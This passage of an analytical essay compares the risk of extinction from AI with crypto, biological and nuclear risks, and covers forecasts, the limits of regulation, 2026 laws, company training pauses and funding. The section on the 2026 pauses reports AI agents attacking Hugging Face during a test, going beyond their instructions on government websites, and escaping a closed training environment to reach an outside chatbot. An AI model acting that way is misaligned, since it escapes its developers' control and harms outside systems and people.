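Some errors may affect only the AI estimates, and these do not cancel out when AI is compared with other technologies. Experts and superforecasters differed most over AI and least over nuclear war, so a general tendency to worry cannot explain the whole gap. The four rows are also not independent. Ord worked at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom, who ran the 2008 survey, and many of the tournament's experts belonged to the same community. The superforecasters' agreement is the most informative because they had the fewest connections to that community and gave the lowest estimates.

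The order below first place is much less secure. Ord thought engineered pathogens 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war seven times as likely to cause extinction. They roughly agree on the ratio between nuclear and natural risks, but not on the ratio between AI and nuclear risks, although Hadshar writes that they agree on both. Ord put the risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war, and the superforecasters put it at about five times. AI's first place also depends on how severe a catastrophe is being considered. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity, almost twice the chance they gave AI.

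Some decisions require only a ranking of the risks. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to avoid these risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the probability of extinction differed eightfold. A comparison with a purely financial disaster does not require a precise figure either. In the earlier example, a technology that might kill everyone outranked an even chance of a $1 trillion loss if the probability of it doing so was above 1 in 160,000. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 600 times that, so it could be several hundred times too high without changing the result. However, this margin would disappear if wording affected the superforecasters' estimates as much as it affected the public's.

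The size of the probability matters most when a precaution would itself do great harm. Suppose a long halt to AI development would remove the whole risk of extinction, but the lost medicines and income would do as much harm as 100 million deaths. If the AI experts' estimate of 3% is right, the halt would avert 240 million expected deaths among people now alive and do more good than harm. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is right, it would avert about 30 million and do more harm than good, unless we also count future generations.

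## Which of these risks can still be reduced

A long halt to AI development would sacrifice more than any other available precaution. Governments have tried less drastic measures, and have tried them for longer on crypto than on AI. The results with crypto are relevant to AI because some AI models now spread in much the same way as crypto software.

### Whom a government can reach

Governments can enforce laws against the exchanges, stablecoin issuers and mining firms around Bitcoin, even though Bitcoin itself has no owner a court could give orders to. In November 2023 Binance, the largest exchange, pleaded guilty to breaking US money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Mining firms have buildings and electricity contracts that inspectors can find. A government has much less power over two people who hold their own coins and pay each other directly.

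Advanced AI involves fewer people to supervise. A few companies train the leading models, mostly on chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A government that controls the supply of these chips can influence who trains the next leading model.

Once an AI model's weights are public, it is hard to control who uses it. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but anyone who has the weights can run a copy on a few servers, and several Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese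 models.

If those figures are right, a safeguard on a closed model delays misuse by three months to a year. Defenders can use that time to repair software or stock vaccines, but after that the safeguard no longer protects anyone from a determined attacker. The delay matters less for the risk of losing control of an AI, because the concern there is the most capable system in existence, and governments can regulate the companies that build it.

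### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China had around two thirds of the world's Bitcoin mining in early 2020, by Cambridge's estimate. After the government banned mining in 2021, the network lost about half its computing power within a couple of months, then regained it by about the end of the year as miners set up in other countries.

Many miners had not left China. *Despite ban, Bitcoin mining continues in China* (Morris, 2022) reports Cambridge figures showing that China had 21% of world mining in December 2021, second only to the United States. *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (Blockhead, 2025) cites different data, from the company Hashrate Index, in which China's share fell to zero and then recovered to 14%, the third largest, by the end of October 2025. *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (South China Morning Post, 2025) attributes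 the return to cheap electricity and a boom in data centres in some energy-rich provinces.

The two sets of figures disagree about the months after the ban, and neither is a direct count. The newsletter article *Bitcoin Miners Built an Empire. AI Wants the Power* points out that Hashrate Index infers location from private data and assumptions, and that miners who are breaking the law have a strong reason to hide. Still, 14% of the network's electricity use in December 2025, which was running at 190 TWh a year, would be about 27 TWh a year, despite a complete ban in a country with an unusually powerful state.

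The ban may have made things worse for the climate at first. Miners lost access to cheap hydropower in south-west China, and Alex de Vries and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the carbon emitted per unit of electricity used for Bitcoin mining rose by about 17%. Profit has moved miners at least as effectively as law. America's estimated computing power for mining fell by 14% in the year to September 2026 without any ban. AI companies were bidding for the same sites, but nobody has worked out how much of the fall is due to them.

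If a country banned training large AI models, evasion would probably spread more slowly than it did after China banned cryptocurrency mining. A miner can start with one container of machines and cheap electricity, whereas a leading training run needs a very large number of scarce chips in one place or closely linked. A ban on using published models would be evaded at least as widely as China's mining ban.

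### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides who paid whom. Many users deposit the same amount into a common pool, and each later withdraws it to a new address without revealing which deposit was theirs. The US Treasury sanctioned it on 8 August 2022, saying that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including more than $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers.

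Nobody could delete the Tornado Cash software, so the sanctions could only affect what people did. In *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) found that the number of transactions fell by about 72% and stayed low. But the total sum on deposit later rose above its old level in every pool except the one for the largest amounts, and a fuller pool hides its users better. The companies that assemble Ethereum's blocks also went on including Tornado Cash payments. Brownworth and colleagues attribute this to principle, since the companies earned lower fees on those blocks.

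They also found that this resistance was fragile. After a court ruled for the Treasury in August 2023, several large block-builders stopped handling the payments. Two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that still included these payments. A network with thousands of participants depended on two firms that a government might have been able to pressure.

On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, an appeals court, held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers in sanctioning Tornado Cash's contracts, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit’s Decision*. The statute allows sanctions on property, and the court found that a contract nobody can alter, delete or keep others from using is not property. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) reports that the lower court had compared the contracts to a vending machine, and that the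 appeals judges rejected the comparison because a vending machine has an owner. The Treasury did not appeal, and its *Notice* to the trial court (2025) confirmed that it had lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025. Prosecutors had more success against individuals. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on the more serious charges.

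Published AI weights resemble these contracts, since a government can act only on the people who make or use them. A 72% fall in use would greatly reduce a harm that grows with the number of users, such as fraud. It would do far less to prevent an attack with a pathogen, because law-abiding users stop first and one remaining group may be enough to carry out the attack. For catastrophic misuse, the useful time to intervene is therefore before the weights are published.

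### The laws in force

By December 2026 the European Union and the United States had laws for both technologies, though the two sets of laws do different work.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties | Toughest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU crypto rules (MiCA) | December 2024 in full | Licences for exchanges; reserves behind stablecoins | Loss of the licence |
| US stablecoin act (GENIUS) | January 2027 at the latest | A dollar of safe assets behind each token | Prison for issuing without permission |
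| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Test the largest models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; recall of the model |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar, with reports within 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation |

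The crypto laws address a failure that has already happened. A token like TerraUSD, which had no adequate reserve, could not qualify under either law. Both laws still have gaps. MiCA excludes services that run without an intermediary, and it requires stablecoin issuers to hold at least 30% of their reserves as bank deposits, the kind of asset that caused trouble for Circle when Silicon Valley Bank failed. But officials can recognize a run and know roughly how much money it takes to prevent one.

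Nobody has comparable knowledge of how to keep a superintelligent system under control, so the AI laws mostly require companies to write down their plans and report what goes wrong. California's maximum fine of $1 million is trivial for the companies its law covers. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, about 80,000 times that amount, when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

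A more serious gap is that a model can do harm before its release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. California requires large developers to send it summaries of their own assessments of internal use, but no state official can order a company to stop training. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants a federal law that would require companies to assess a model whenever they begin to train it or use it internally, and let regulators block either step.

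The state laws may not last, because Congress has debated overriding them with a federal law. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants any federal bill to set minimum requirements that states can exceed. A weak federal law that overrode the state laws would leave American AI companies with fewer duties than they have now.

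### The pauses of 2026

Several AI companies have now slowed down on their own, at least briefly. Until 2026, people commonly said that none would, because a rival would overtake it.

OpenAI was the first to pause frontier training, after the attack on Hugging Face. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company announced the pause in August and said it had moved resources to safety. It paused again in late September, and reports differ on the trigger. Teknisk Ukeblad's Norwegian report, *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, links the second pause to agents that had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, and adds that OpenAI expected to need more pauses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* attributes it to an agent in training that got out of a supposedly closed environment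 and reached an outside chatbot.

A pause of a few weeks in training exposed faults and led OpenAI to adopt a stricter rule. During the pause, the company had its own agents look for holes in the few outside connections it still allowed, and they found weaknesses in almost every one. Training resumed in October with the internet cut off.

OpenAI also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites this as an example of how the company paces its releases. OpenAI had released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use the day before, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Exame also reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said unreleased models had become harder to control in internal tests. There is little doubt about the models' abilities. Two communities that check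 mathematics by computer say they have verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

In September, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and on 30 November he announced the steps Anthropic would take in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company has delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay did not follow an incident. According to UA.News, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others, while smaller experiments continue. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

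Amodei still calls completely stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. He considers a six-week delay a large sacrifice when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure he has a point, since six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the race to driving through thick fog near a cliff, where the driver has to stop, not just slow down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he assumes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of models to get from the start of self-improvement to a dangerous level. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 12 weeks in all. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy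 behind the delay. He argues that Anthropic wants to lead so that others will copy its safety practices, but that its lead also draws them into racing towards superintelligence.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that outsiders can check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and the company decides for itself when its security work is good enough. It also kept releasing new models, on 22 September and 9 November. But Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one in its share sale documents, where a false statement could bring legal penalties.

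Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors, which is four to six times as long as the wait his company, Anthropic, has adopted. Anthropic calls its own measures experiments, and Diario TI reports his view that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. Companies have shown that they will accept delays of weeks, but none has yet given up its competitive position, and nothing in 2026 suggests that one would do so alone.

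A shared limit might require more of developers. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that they agree not to pass a common ceiling on capability until they can monitor their models better. He suggests measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that this is difficult because each company tests on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing that score. So far no company has signed anything.

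Cryptocurrency has no real equivalent to these pauses. When China shut down its Bitcoin miners, miners elsewhere earned the coins instead, and Bitcoin has no leader who could have asked them to pause.

### Who already works on each risk

People in the field estimate that charities spent more than $100 million on AI safety in 2024. That year the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises American financial markets, had a budget of about $2.1 billion, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had $365 million. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance said it spent $213 million on compliance in 2023.

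These figures suggest that AI safety is far more neglected, but they don't measure the same thing. Most of the two regulators' work has nothing to do with crypto. Binance's money went largely to checking customers' identities and looking for laundered funds, which does little to prevent a crash. The charities' total leaves out spending by governments and AI companies, and the companies don't publish what they spend on safety.

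The 2024 total is also out of date. If Anthropic is moving about 150 people and each costs $1 million a year (an invented but plausible figure), the transfer is worth $150 million a year, more than all the charities together spent in 2024. AI safety has become less neglected, so an extra million dollars probably achieves less than it did two years ago. Work that companies have no commercial reason to fund, such as independent checks of their claims, may still be nearly as neglected as it was.

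### Where the next dollar does most

As the worked example showed, spending the next dollar on a larger risk can do less good than spending it on a smaller one. The same formula can test whether this applies to AI, even with rough inputs.

The lowest of the earlier estimates of extinction from AI, the superforecasters' 0.38%, amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. The invented $1 trillion crypto crash from the worked example is equivalent to 50,000 deaths. If the world spent $1 billion a year on each problem, and doubling this would remove 10% of the crypto risk but only 1% of the AI risk, an extra $1 million would avert about 300 expected deaths from AI and the equivalent of 5 from crypto.

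Reducing crypto risk would have to be more than 600 times as tractable as reducing AI risk to be the better use of money, and Kwa thought even a hundredfold gap a very strong claim. If AI risk already received ten times as much money as crypto risk, the required gap would fall to about 60. A gap that size is conceivable, because regulators know how to make a stablecoin hold good reserves, while nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. But much of the work on stablecoins now consists of enforcing existing laws, and another million dollars would add little to it. On these figures, AI is the larger risk, and reducing it is the better use of additional money. Someone who thinks the 0.38% figure is hundreds of times too high could reasonably disagree.

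The order is less certain between AI and engineered biology. Ord and the tournament's experts thought AI about three times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause the worst outcomes. If current spending on the two were equal, biology would be the better choice if doubling its spending removed more than three times as large a share of its risk as doubling AI's would. That is easy to imagine. Mirror bacteria, for example, could be relatively easy to prevent because apparently no one is trying to build them yet. But the superforecasters thought AI 38 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause the worst outcomes, which would make it much harder for biology to come out ahead. A donor choosing between AI and biology therefore has to decide whose estimates to trust, which is mostly unnecessary when choosing between AI and crypto.
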